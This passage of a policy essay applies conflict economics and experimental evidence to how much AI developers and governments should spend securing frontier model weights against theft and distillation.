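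According to *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order rules out mandatory licensing and invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. It also sets up a voluntary clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share information about software flaws and distribute fixes. This is close to the kind of shared defence that Bono expects markets to undersupply. But the order deals mainly with what AI models can do to other people's computers, and much less with how well developers guard the models.

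Some commentators want the government to go further. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued on 30 November that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Mills reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill in September that would make developers give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release. The bill is meant for testing what the models can do, not for protecting their weights.

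### Paying, requiring and providing

We can compare the policies simply by using the $4 billion theft that would also cost outsiders $12 billion. The figures are invented. The calculation assumes, as before, that there will be one attempt, and also that public and private money buy equally good security.

| Policy | Developer pays ($ billion) | Government pays ($ billion) | Total security spending ($ billion) | Chance of theft |
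|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the developer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Provide $0.5 billion of security | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Pay 75% of the developer's security costs | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| Require $1.5 billion of security | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| Provide $1.5 billion of security | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.5% |

The second row shows the risk that public money will replace private money. The developer wanted only $0.5 billion of security, so when the government provides that amount, the developer stops paying and the weights are no safer. In this example, government provision makes the weights safer only if it exceeds what the developer would have bought. Paying a share of each dollar the developer spends on security works better because it makes additional security cheaper for the developer.

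Much the same happens in the deterrence example, where 10 units of government protection let the developer cut its own fortification by 8 and produce 8 more units. Because the government spent 10, the two together are slightly worse off. If θ is 4 instead of 0.25, the developer tolerates theft, and the same help leads it to cut its fortification from 50 units to 45 and produce more. The predator then attacks harder because there is more to steal, and the developer still loses exactly half of its output, so the weights are no more secure.

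To set the right subsidy, a government needs to know what fraction of the harm falls on outsiders, which is 75% in this example. It does not need to know how well each security measure works, because the developer has its own reasons to choose good ones. But it has to stop the developer from relabelling ordinary expenses as security. Subsidising only some developers could also lead attackers to target the others.

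A security requirement costs the government little and applies to every competitor at once, so it is the most direct answer to the race to the bottom. In the example, it leaves the developer $0.5 billion worse off while reducing outsiders' expected losses by $1.5 billion. But the regulator has to know how much security is enough and be able to check that a company has it. A company can also meet a spending requirement without closing the easiest route for an attacker, so a test attack would be a better check than auditing its budget. Uniform rules would burden small developers most, and Anthropic suggests sparing them unnecessary compliance costs.

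Direct provision makes most sense for things that companies cannot buy, such as secret intelligence. It also gives the government the most control over AI developers, and Grossman's work suggests some caution about that. In *Make us a king*, he models a state that guards producers but taxes them for the benefit of a ruling elite. With θ at 0.25, such a state would take all but about 17% of producers' potential output, whereas they keep 64% when they guard alone. In his model, everyone is better off with this state only if θ is above about 3. At that level, theft would do so much damage without a state that preventing it is very valuable, and the state must also keep taxes low enough that producers do not turn to theft themselves.

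Grossman notes that real citizens may be able to remove a government that exploits them. For AI developers, the risks are more likely to be secrecy, favouritism and sudden orders than an 83% tax, which nobody is proposing. The White House finalised the framework for its voluntary testing programme in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read it were large and that the government had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a licensing system in practice.

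A government can act abruptly, as the United States did in June. Mills reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to transfer its Mythos and Fable models to foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The department acted because of a reported way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

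One country's programme could also lead others to spend more. Grossman argues that if states existed only to fight other states, their citizens would be worse off than in a world without states, because each state would force the others to spend more on conflict. Fortifications do not themselves threaten other countries, but the agencies that Nevo would ask to test American defences also carry out attacks abroad. A government that spends more on protecting its own companies' weights may also spend more on stealing other countries' weights.

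A secure facility could also go unused. A company that moved its research there would accept slower work and tighter rules while its competitors did not, so the race to the bottom would discourage it from moving even if the facility were free. Nevo's pilot sites would have some use from the start, because they would run sensitive models for government clients and could take in other models in an emergency. The full-scale sites would have no such guarantee, so a government would need to decide which models have to move in, and when, before spending tens of billions of dollars on the facilities.

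## Whether stronger defences discourage attackers

Better security may change how hard attackers try. The case for deterrence assumes that attackers give up once the defences are strong enough, whereas the expected-loss rule assumes that their effort stays the same. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends partly on what attackers can learn about the defences before deciding how hard to try.

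### What the attacker has to know

To deter an attacker, a developer must build its defences first, be unable to reverse them, and let the attacker see them. AI developers only partly meet these conditions. A data centre's walls are there before any particular break-in, but a serious attack can take months to prepare, and a security team may change its software and access rules every week. Attackers can also change their plans during that time. Bono points out that they adapt in real time, whereas defenders must check that each fix is safe and won't take important systems offline.

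A developer can also relax many of its rules without outsiders noticing. Public commitments make this harder but do not prevent it, as Anthropic showed when it narrowed its ASL-3 standard.

Visibility is the hardest condition to meet, because developers have good reasons to keep their defences secret. A description detailed enough to deter an attacker might also help the attacker find a way in. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, show how much secrecy could matter in contests where the second player can pay to find out how much effort the first player has made. If finding out costs anything, the first player loses all the advantage of moving first.

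To see why, suppose the developer with 100 units plans to spend 20 on fortification, which is just enough for deterrence when θ is 0.25. A predator that expects this has no reason to pay to confirm it. But if the predator doesn't check, the developer can gain by spending less than 20 units, and the predator can work that out too. The outcome is therefore the same as if they had chosen at the same time. The developer spends about 14.6 units on fortification and keeps 70.7 units of output instead of 80. These figures come from applying Morgan and Várdy's reasoning to the developer example, not from their paper.

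Other economists have found the advantage of moving first less fragile. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, had argued that even slight errors in observing the first move eliminate it. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this holds only if the players never randomise. When the errors are small, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which players randomise and the outcome is close to the one under perfect observation. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second player choose how precise the information they buy is, and finds that a first mover who acts unpredictably can keep the whole advantage. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game that differed in how well the second player could see the first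 move. It found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. Secrecy therefore probably weakens deterrence without eliminating it.

What the attacker observes also matters. Morgan and Várdy found that the first mover keeps its full advantage if the second player can cheaply observe how effective the first player's effort was, rather than the amount of effort. They compare this to a long jumper who sees how far a rival jumped but not how hard the rival tried. Luck affects the distance, so looking is worthwhile even if the effort was predictable.

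An attacker that probes a company's network, or tries to bribe one of its employees, learns about effectiveness in this sense. Several failed attempts may discourage it more than news of a large security budget would. A developer could also announce that a skilled team had tested its defences and failed to steal the weights, without explaining how the defences work. Such a test would provide little evidence about the routes that the team did not try.

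A shielded building is hard to hide, but software that monitors staff is nearly invisible from outside. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies cases in which an attacker observes some of a defender's actions but not all of them. A developer's hidden measures can still stop an attack, but only measures that an attacker knows about or suspects can discourage an attempt.

Secrecy may matter less for how a developer divides its security budget than for how large the budget should be. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) considers defenders who allocate limited resources among possible targets. In one class of these games, the defender should make the same choice whether it commits first or both sides move at once. That result takes the defender's total resources as given, whereas in the developer example the total changes from 20 units to 14.6.

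### Other ways to be left alone

Grossman's three other routes to full security differ in how much they depend on visible defences. One is a fixed cost, k, that an attacker must incur before it can take anything. If k is large enough relative to what the owner has, the attacker stays away even when the owner spends nothing on defence.

In the developer example, the fixed cost k would have to be at least 100 units to deter an attack on its own, because even the smallest attack on an undefended developer takes everything. A smaller fixed cost deters the predator only when combined with fortification that the predator knows about. If k were 10, deterrence would also take 10 units of fortification. But if the predator could not see them, the developer would be tempted to drop them, and the predator would then gain far more than its fixed cost of 10 by taking the undefended 100 units.

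Laws and other social institutions can also add directly to the owner's defence. Grossman represents this by adding a constant to h in the contest formula. In the developer example, a constant of 25 would make any attack unprofitable even if the developer spent nothing on fortification. Without the constant, the developer would need to spend only 20 units, because that spending would leave 80 units of output to steal instead of 100.

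With that much outside protection, it no longer matters whether the predator can see the developer's own defences. Government protection could therefore be especially useful to developers who keep their defences secret, as long as attackers know about the government's protection. Laws alone offer less protection, because the threat of prison may deter a dishonest employee but does little against a foreign agency whose hackers stay in their own country.

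Repeated dealings are the remaining way to protect property, but they work only if the thief would lose more from a broken truce than it would gain from the theft. Suppose a country would gain 30 units from a single theft, but discovery would end a truce worth 5 units a year to it. If the country discounts the future at 10% a year, the truce is worth 50 units, so the country will not steal. But if the victim would notice only half of thefts, the expected loss from stealing falls to 25 units, and the truce fails.

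A truce over model weights would face this difficulty because theft by copying leaves the original file in place, so the owner may not notice. A truce may work better between AI companies that hire each other's former staff and share many suppliers, because they have more to lose from a scandal and more ways to hear about a theft.

### Why half-measures can attract more effort

A predator with ample resources does not steadily reduce its effort as fortification rises. In the developer example, its best attack is

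g = (√(θh(N − h)) − h)/θ

for any h below the deterrence level. This follows from the condition that the last unit of attack effort just pays for itself. The formula and the figures below belong to the illustrative example, and the table again uses N = 100 and θ = 0.25.

| Fortification (h) | Predator's best attack (g) | Output kept by developer | Predator's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 19.9 | 63.2 |
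| 5 | 23.6 | 43.6 | 27.8 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| 15 | 11.4 | 71.4 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 80.0 | 0 |

When the developer has only 1 unit of fortification, the predator can take four fifths of its output with about 16 units of attack effort, and more effort would add little. At 5 units of fortification, the predator has to work harder, but it can still gain enough to make the extra effort worthwhile. As fortification rises further, the potential gain no longer justifies as much effort, so the attack shrinks until it stops at 20 units of fortification.

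The attack is largest when

h = (N/2) · (1 − 1/√(1 + θ))

which is about 5.3 units here. For any θ up to 1, the peak comes at between 25% and 30% of the fortification needed for deterrence. A developer that starts with almost no security should therefore expect more serious attacks after its first improvements.

The improvements still help the developer. With each row of the table, it keeps more output and the predator's net gain falls. When the developer goes from 1 unit of fortification to 5, attack effort rises by almost half, but the output the developer keeps more than doubles. The number of attempted break-ins is therefore a poor measure of whether security spending is working.

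A predator with only 2 units to spend behaves differently. It spends both in each of the first four rows and nothing in the last, so a developer facing it would see no change in the attacks until they stopped.

### Attackers who adapt to the defences

In the developer example, a unit of fortification is equally useful however much the predator spends on learning to get around it. Bono drops that assumption in *The Adversarial Discount*, which models attackers and defenders who both invest in AI tools. The chance of a breach is

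q = q₀A / (q₀A + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests in AI, d is the defender's investment, and s measures how much useful information the defender's systems can draw on. The attacker's investment raises the strength of the attack, A, from a starting value of 1. It also lowers δ, the effectiveness of each unit of the defender's investment, because attackers learn to evade the particular defences they face. Bono calls this lost effectiveness the adversarial discount.

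Suppose that q₀ is 20% and the defender has invested enough that δds is 4. If the attacker has not invested in AI, the chance of a breach is 4.8%. An AI investment that doubles A raises the chance to 9.1%, and one that also halves δ raises it to 14.3%. The defender's investment still helps, because without it the stronger attack would succeed 33% of the time.

The erosion also gives attackers a reason to respond to better defences, because the more a company relies on automated detection, the more an attacker gains by learning to fool it. Bono finds that when erosion is slight, attacks with AI stop being profitable at a moderate level of defence. When erosion is moderate, the attacker's investment rises with the defender's at first, then falls once the defences are strong enough to outweigh what the attacker gains by eroding them. When erosion is severe, attackers keep investing heavily and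 both sides end up in an expensive stalemate.

Defenders can reduce the erosion by attacking their own systems with AI and fixing the flaws they find. Bono expects this to help but not to solve the problem, because finding a flaw is often easier than safely changing a working system.

In Bono's main model, neither side commits first. Each keeps responding to the other's current investment, and if there is only one equilibrium, they reach it wherever they start. A defender that invests late ends up with the same level of security as one that invests early, but suffers more breaches along the way.

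Fixed costs also work differently in this model than in Grossman's. Bono argues that when adopting AI for attacks was expensive, attackers preferred conventional methods until defenders had invested so much in AI that using it to erode their defences became worthwhile. So better defences could provoke attackers into adopting AI. Bono assumes that adopting it costs about nothing today, so attackers will use AI whatever defenders do. A developer can't count on the price of hacking tools to keep criminals away, although recruiting an insider or breaking into a building may still be expensive.

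The number of places where an attacker might get in also matters. Bono finds that when clues from one place don't help with another, the effect of a fixed defensive effort on each place shrinks towards zero as the number of places grows. For example, if the whole effort would cut an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 0.2% with only one place to guard, spreading it over many places would leave the chance at each one closer to 2%.

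If the attacker tries all 38 routes to model weights that RAND lists, and the defender spreads the same effort evenly over them, the chance that at least one route works falls only from 54% to 46%. If every clue were equally useful everywhere, it would fall to less than 8%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a developer could spend a lot on security and still do little to discourage a patient attacker.

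Sharing clues within a company may also change which attacks people attempt. An elaborate attack leaves traces in every system it touches, so a defender that connects those traces makes simple attacks relatively more attractive. In an extension of the main model, Bono finds that attackers stop using elaborate methods once the defender is good enough at connecting traces. A state that badly wants the target would change tactics rather than give up.

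### Predators and prey in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether people respond to defences as these models assume. The most direct test is Carter and Anderton's *An experimental test of a predator–prey model of appropriation* (2001), which used the predator–prey model from Grossman and Kim's *Predation and production*.

According to Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, subjects alternated between the two roles and met randomly chosen opponents in one-off encounters. The defender chose first, and the attacker saw that choice before choosing. Anderton and Carter (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict*, an earlier version of the paper, also describe a series of eight single plays. One-off encounters give an attacker no reason to hold back in the hope of better treatment later.

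Carter and Anderton tested three values of θ, one for each type of outcome in the model. At the lowest value, the defender should fortify enough to prevent any attack. At the middle value, deterrence would take too many of the defender's resources, and the attacker should put all of its own into predation. At the highest value, attack is so effective that the attacker can take most of what is available with only part of its resources, so it should use the rest for production.

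The subjects followed these predictions closely. In the survey *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, Abbink reports that more than half of all outcomes matched the theory exactly, as did more than two thirds in the final periods. Attackers chose the most profitable response to the defence they saw 86.3% of the time. Defenders, who had to predict how the attacker would respond, made their best choice 64.8% of the time. This is good evidence that ordinary people will stop attacking when they can see that attacking is unprofitable. It also suggests that choosing the right level of defence is harder than responding to it.

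Duffy and Kim found that defence was harder still in groups. They had ten people choose in each of 30 rounds whether to be producers or predators, with θ at 3.4. In one version, each producer also chose what share of their time to spend on defence. The theory predicted that producers would spend 70% of their time on defence and that seven of the ten people would become predators. In the last ten rounds, producers spent an average of 56%, and there were slightly more predators than predicted. In two rounds of one session, everybody chose to be a predator, so nobody produced anything.

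In another version, an eleventh person set a defence level for all producers, fixed for the round, and announced it before the others chose their roles. The theory predicted a defence level of 80% and no predators. In the last ten rounds, the average level was 79%, and on average fewer than one of the ten people chose predation. The people setting the level repeatedly tried 70%, hoping that everyone would continue to produce, but with little success.

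That result supports the idea that a public and irreversible defence can nearly end predation. But besides the difference in visibility, the second version also replaced many individual decisions with one for the whole group. Some of the improvement may have come from that change, which would be consistent with the case for collective guarding.

Visible spending does not discourage rivals in every kind of contest. Nelson and Ryvkin (2024), in *Contests with sequential moves*, had 333 students compete in groups of three for a prize of 240 points. Each player's chance of winning was proportional to the points they spent. In one version, one player moved first and the other two saw how much that player spent. The theory predicted that the first player would spend 90 points and the others would hold back, spending 45 each. On average, first movers spent 89, but the others spent 71.

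When all three players moved in turn, the last should have spent the least, about 40 points, but spent the most, about 80. Nelson and Ryvkin conclude that later players responded aggressively to earlier spending, and that first movers learned to accommodate them.

Two differences may explain why deterrence worked so much better in Carter and Anderton's study. At their lowest θ, the best response to a strong defence was to stop attacking, which is easier to recognise than the exact amount by which to cut back. Their attackers could also use their resources for production, whereas everyone in Nelson and Ryvkin's contest was competing for the same prize, and some people may simply have wanted to win. When all three players in that contest moved at once, they spent as if winning were worth 1.5 times the prize. If the predator in the developer example overvalued its loot by the same proportion,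 deterring it would take about 27 units of fortification instead of 20.

The fixed order of moves probably helped as well. Abbink describes a 2008 experiment by Powell and Wilson in which six people could invest in attack or defence, and attack each other, at any time. Some groups earned 71% of what they could have, and others only 14%. A contest in which both sides keep changing their methods is more like Powell and Wilson's experiment than Carter and Anderton's, and its outcome may be much harder to predict.

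### From students to intelligence services

Most subjects in these experiments were students playing for modest sums. Abbink notes that laboratory studies let researchers change one factor at a time, but that the artificial setting may limit how far the results apply elsewhere. Kimbrough, Laughren and Sheremeta (2017) reviewed laboratory and field evidence in *War and Conflict in Economics* and found that it often confirms the basic implications of conflict theory but also raises important challenges to the theory.

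Carter and Anderton's subjects were students, but professional analysts should be at least as good at working out whether an attack is worthwhile. The bigger problem is probably that the subjects knew θ, saw the defence for free and earned money for choosing well. An intelligence service has to guess how effective its attack will be, and its officers may win promotion for a successful theft even if it cost more than it was worth.

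An intelligence service also may not compare theft with production at all. In the closest experiment, *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict* (Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues, 2024), pairs of attackers and defenders played 60 rounds, with 20 units each per round. An attacker who outspent the defender took everything the defender had left. Both sides could also invest in production in 59 of the pairs, but not in the other 62.

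In theory, attackers should have spent about 5 units per round with or without the production option. With it, they stayed close to that. Without it, they spent significantly more than was profitable, even though they could have kept the units they did not spend. Fighting was less intense with the production option but not clearly less frequent, and attackers won about as often (27% of rounds with it, 30% without). An agency that loses any budget it does not spend has even less reason to hold back.

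Such an agency could still have other targets. Suppose that each unit of effort would bring it w units of value elsewhere. It will then leave the developer alone if

h ≥ θN/(w + θ)

When θ is 0.25 and w is 2, 11 units of fortification are enough to deter the agency, compared with 20 in the original example. But if the agency had no other use for its budget, the developer could not deter it without giving up all production.

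An agency that sees a developer's defences might instead choose another company's weights, ordinary military secrets, or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and requires no break-in. This could happen even if the agency never considers producing anything. The developer would then be safer, but the agency would be stealing as much as before.

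## What changes when the stolen good is copied

Unlike a farmer whose grain is stolen, a developer whose model weights are copied still has a model that works as well as before. In the examples of deterrence and toleration, the developer lost exactly what the predator took. When weights are copied, the thief can gain far more than the developer loses, or far less.

### Inventors and pirates

Grossman's *Inventors and Pirates* (circulated in 2000, published in 2005) applies his model of producers and predators to the theft of ideas. Each person has some creative talent and chooses to be either an inventor or a pirate. Pirates take part of the revenue from other people's ideas, through unauthorised imitations as well as illegal copies. Inventors divide their time between creating ideas and guarding them. Guarding can mean using locks, encryption, patents or lawyers, or choosing to work on less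 valuable ideas that are harder to pirate.

The share of revenue an inventor keeps follows the formula from *Make us a king*, with inventors in place of producers and pirates in place of predators. Here θ describes the environment for piracy, including technology and law. Music compression raised θ, for example, and better encryption would lower it. If everyone is equally talented, the results are also the same as in the *Make us a king* model.

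Grossman then adds a few geniuses, who are much better than other people at inventing but no better at piracy. Suppose one person in a group of ten could create ideas worth 100 and each of the others could create ideas worth 1. The other nine all become pirates. The genius takes their number as given and spends 60% of the time guarding and the rest creating ideas worth 40. The next table compares this outcome with two others, again for θ = 0.25.

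| Time inventors spend guarding | Value of ideas created by all ten | Genius's income | Income of each other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 20% | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| 60% (the genius's own choice) | 40 | 16 | 2.7 |
| Just over 96% | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the genius guards much less and creates twice as much, but the pirates take nine tenths of the revenue. In the last row, inventors guard so heavily that piracy is certain to earn less than inventing, so nobody is a pirate, but inventors have hardly any time left to invent. Piracy might stop at a lower level of guarding, about 73% of inventors' time, but the group would still create ideas worth only 29.

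Grossman concludes that inventors probably guard their ideas too much, because they care about who gets the revenue, which doesn't affect the total value of ideas. Inventors also ignore how their guarding discourages others from piracy, which leads them to guard too little, but this matters little when the pirates would have invented almost nothing anyway.

He also finds that, for a given average level of talent, having geniuses can raise the total value of ideas, because less talent is wasted among pirates. His formulas imply that this needs a fairly high θ. When θ is 0.25, geniuses must make up more than 44% of the population, but when θ is 4, 1% can be enough.

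Frontier AI resembles the case with geniuses in one respect, since very few organisations can train the best models. A criminal group that cannot steal the weights will not start training frontier models instead. But a rival company with its own researchers might well train a better model if it could not steal one.

But even this model does not really allow for copying. Grossman assumes that buyers spend the same total amount on an idea however many pirates sell it, so the inventor loses whatever the pirates earn. He notes that a full welfare analysis would also count the benefit to consumers, who may pay less for pirated ideas and use them more.

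### Separating the thief's gain from the owner's loss

Two numbers are enough to add copying to the example of the developer with 100 units. The first is the earlier v, the value of the output to the thief as a multiple of its value to the developer. The second, λ (lambda), is the fraction of the output's value that the developer loses if the theft succeeds completely. For stolen grain, both are 1. The contest formula now determines the thief's chance of getting a copy. The results below are illustrations and do not come from Grossman's paper.

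The thief's decision depends on v and not on λ, so deterrence still takes the share θv/(1 + θv) of the developer's resources. The developer then keeps 100/(1 + θv) units. If it spends nothing on guarding, any attack succeeds and it keeps 100(1 − λ). Deterrence is the better of these two policies only if

λ > θv/(1 + θv)

When θ is 0.25, a developer should prefer deterrence to no guarding if a theft would cost it more than 20% of its output's value at v = 1, or more than 50% at v = 4. Deterrence is more expensive when the thief values the weights more, so it is worth paying for only if the developer's own loss would also be large.

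A developer can also choose something in between. If it spends h units, and h is too little for deterrence, the thief will add effort until the last unit only just pays. The developer then keeps, on average,

(1 − λ)(N − h) + λ√(h(N − h)/(θv))

The first term is what the developer would keep even if theft were certain, and the second is what guarding adds. The first few units of guarding are always worth more than they cost, because an undefended developer loses its weights to even the smallest attack. Full deterrence beats every lower level of guarding only if λ is at least 2θv/(1 + θv), twice the earlier threshold.

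| Value to the thief (v) | Lowest λ at which deterrence beats no guarding | Lowest λ at which deterrence beats any partial guarding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 71% | Never |

Suppose v is 1 and a theft would cost the developer 30% of its output's value. Deterring theft would leave the developer with 80 units, and not guarding at all would leave it with 70. It does best by spending 12 units on guarding, which leaves it with 81.1 on average. This is another reason to accept some theft, and unlike the earlier one, it does not require the thief to be poor.

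### When outsiders lose more than the owner

Now suppose the developer would lose only 10% from a theft, but everyone other than the thief, including the developer, would lose 60% in total. With v still at 1, the developer does best by spending 1.2 units. The thief then has a 78% chance of getting the weights, and the developer keeps 91.1 units on average. Subtracting the harm to outsiders leaves society with only about 52.5 units.

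Deterrence would leave both the developer and society with 80 units. The developer would be 11 units worse off than if it made its own choice, and outsiders would avoid losses of almost 39 units. Public money or a legal requirement could close this gap. *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in the security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

If v is 4, the large harm to outsiders still justifies much more guarding than the developer would choose, but it no longer justifies full deterrence, because that would take half of the developer's resources. The best level for society is about 22 units, which leaves a 46% chance of theft.

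These figures leave out the thief's gain, which is large when the good is copied. If λ is 10% and v is 1, an undefended developer keeps 90 units and the thief gains nearly 100, so together they have almost 190. With deterrence, they have 80 in total. Theft of grain can never raise the total in this way. Whether the thief's gain counts as a benefit to society depends on who the thief is and what it does with the model. Someone who thinks a rival state's progress in AI is dangerous would count that state's gain as a loss to society, while a small company that used the same weights to offer cheaper medical advice might be doing some good.

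Copying also makes it riskier to tolerate several thieves at once, because each can take a full copy. If four thieves each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets the weights is 76%. However, the second theft may do less damage than the first, and guarding the weights is pointless once a thief has published them.

### How long a stolen model stays valuable

Both λ and v depend on how much better the stolen model is than the best model available legally. Comparing it with open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough measure of that advantage.

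Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the scores of the best open models. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

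The lag seems to be longer for cyber capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. The British government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Suppose a new model's advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over four months. A thief who steals the weights on release day gets all of it. A thief who steals them two months later starts with half the advantage, and it lasts half as long, so the theft is worth a quarter as much. If v was 1 on release day, it is 0.25 by then, and the fortification needed for deterrence has fallen from 20 units to about 6. Security that only delays a thief by a couple of months can therefore be worth a lot.

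Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the gap resets with every release cycle, so a developer that keeps releasing better models always has something worth stealing. The lags may also understate what a thief could gain. Raschka compared open models only with publicly available closed models, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. A thief would probably gain the most by stealing those private models.

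### Lost sales, misuse and chips

Open models already compete with closed ones for customers, which limits how much additional business a theft could take away. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September was three points behind the leading closed model on one widely used index and was sold at 60% of the price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. They also describe the fear that AI models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' profit margins.

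This evidence could support a low λ or a high one. A developer that faces strong, cheap competitors has less to lose from one more. But if customers pay extra mainly for the last few months of progress, a thief who sells that progress could wipe out most of the profit. λ probably also depends on whether the thief can sell openly. Few large companies would knowingly build their products on a stolen model, and an intelligence agency that uses the weights in secret takes no customers.

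Misuse adds more to society's loss than to the developer's. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or potentially harmful biology.

That finding also weakens the case for guarding a closed model of similar ability, since criminals can already download one that does not refuse. By stealing the newest model, they would gain only its additional ability. Getting that ability a few months earlier may hardly matter for ordinary fraud, but it could matter a great deal if the newest model is the first that can help somebody make a biological weapon and governments need those months to prepare.

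Restrictions on chips can make weights cheaper to protect, because the thief also needs computing power to run the stolen model. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power. If a thief could serve only a tenth as many customers as the developer, v might be about 0.1 for commercial purposes, and deterrence would take only 2.4 of the developer's 100 units.

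They help less against thieves who do not need many chips. A group planning a single attack may need little computing time, and a military can give its most important projects priority. For such thieves, v could be well above 1 even when chips are scarce, so a developer should estimate v separately for each kind of thief it expects.

### The cheaper route to a similar model

A company can also learn from a rival's model by distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers. Many companies use distillation legitimately, for example to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

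On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies alleged that these companies had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. They accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but called these campaigns malicious and industrial in scale.

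China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations as groundless the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who say the companies trained on their work illegally.

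CNAS points out that distillation gets around the protection that American companies have invested heavily in. For a developer deciding how much to spend on guarding weights, this matters more than the legal dispute.

The example can show how much this reduces the value of guarding. Suppose that v is 1 and a theft would cost the developer 30% of its output's value, as before. Distillation gives the rival some fraction of the benefit of having the weights and causes the developer the same fraction of the loss. It costs the rival almost nothing, so the rival uses it however well the developer guards its weights. A theft would then add only the rest of the benefit and the loss.

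| Fraction of the benefit available through distillation | Best spending on guarding weights | Output kept | Gain compared with no guarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 | 81.1 | 11.1 |
| 30% | 9.4 | 78.1 | 8.1 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 74.8 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 71.3 | 1.3 |

If a rival can get 60% of the benefit of stealing the weights through distillation, the developer should halve its spending on guarding them. It also gains less than half as much from that spending as it would if distillation were impossible. The rival has less reason to break in, so less security is enough, but there is also less left to protect. An open-weight model that is nearly as good as the guarded one has a similar effect on the rival's incentives.

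Guarding weights and stopping distillation are therefore worth more together than separately. If the developer could also stop distillation, guarding its weights would gain it 11.1 units instead of 4.8. But stopping distillation alone would make the weights a more attractive target, since a rival that had been getting 60% of the benefit legally or semi-legally would now have to steal the weights to get any. A developer should expect more attempts to steal its weights once it cracks down on distillation, so it should strengthen its defences before doing so.

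### How much distillation explains

The fractions in the table are invented, and nobody knows the real one. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

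CNAS sides more with the official but explains why the question is hard to settle. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outside researchers have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Comparing finished models does not help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles. This could be because science and coding skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies put their limited resources into the most profitable skills.

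CNAS therefore relies on indirect evidence. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and three Chinese companies. By one outside estimate, these total 150 to 400 billion tokens. Even divided among the three companies, that is far more than the roughly 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in the stage of training where its R1 model learned to imitate good answers. CNAS adds that if distillation did not help the companies, such an effort would be a remarkable strategic error.

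This evidence shows that the companies found distillation worth paying for, but not that it explains most of their progress. Asking a model millions of questions costs much less than training a frontier model from scratch, so even a modest improvement could justify the expense. The volume of text is also a poor guide to its value, because a model can learn more from some answers than from others.

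### What a distilled copy leaves out

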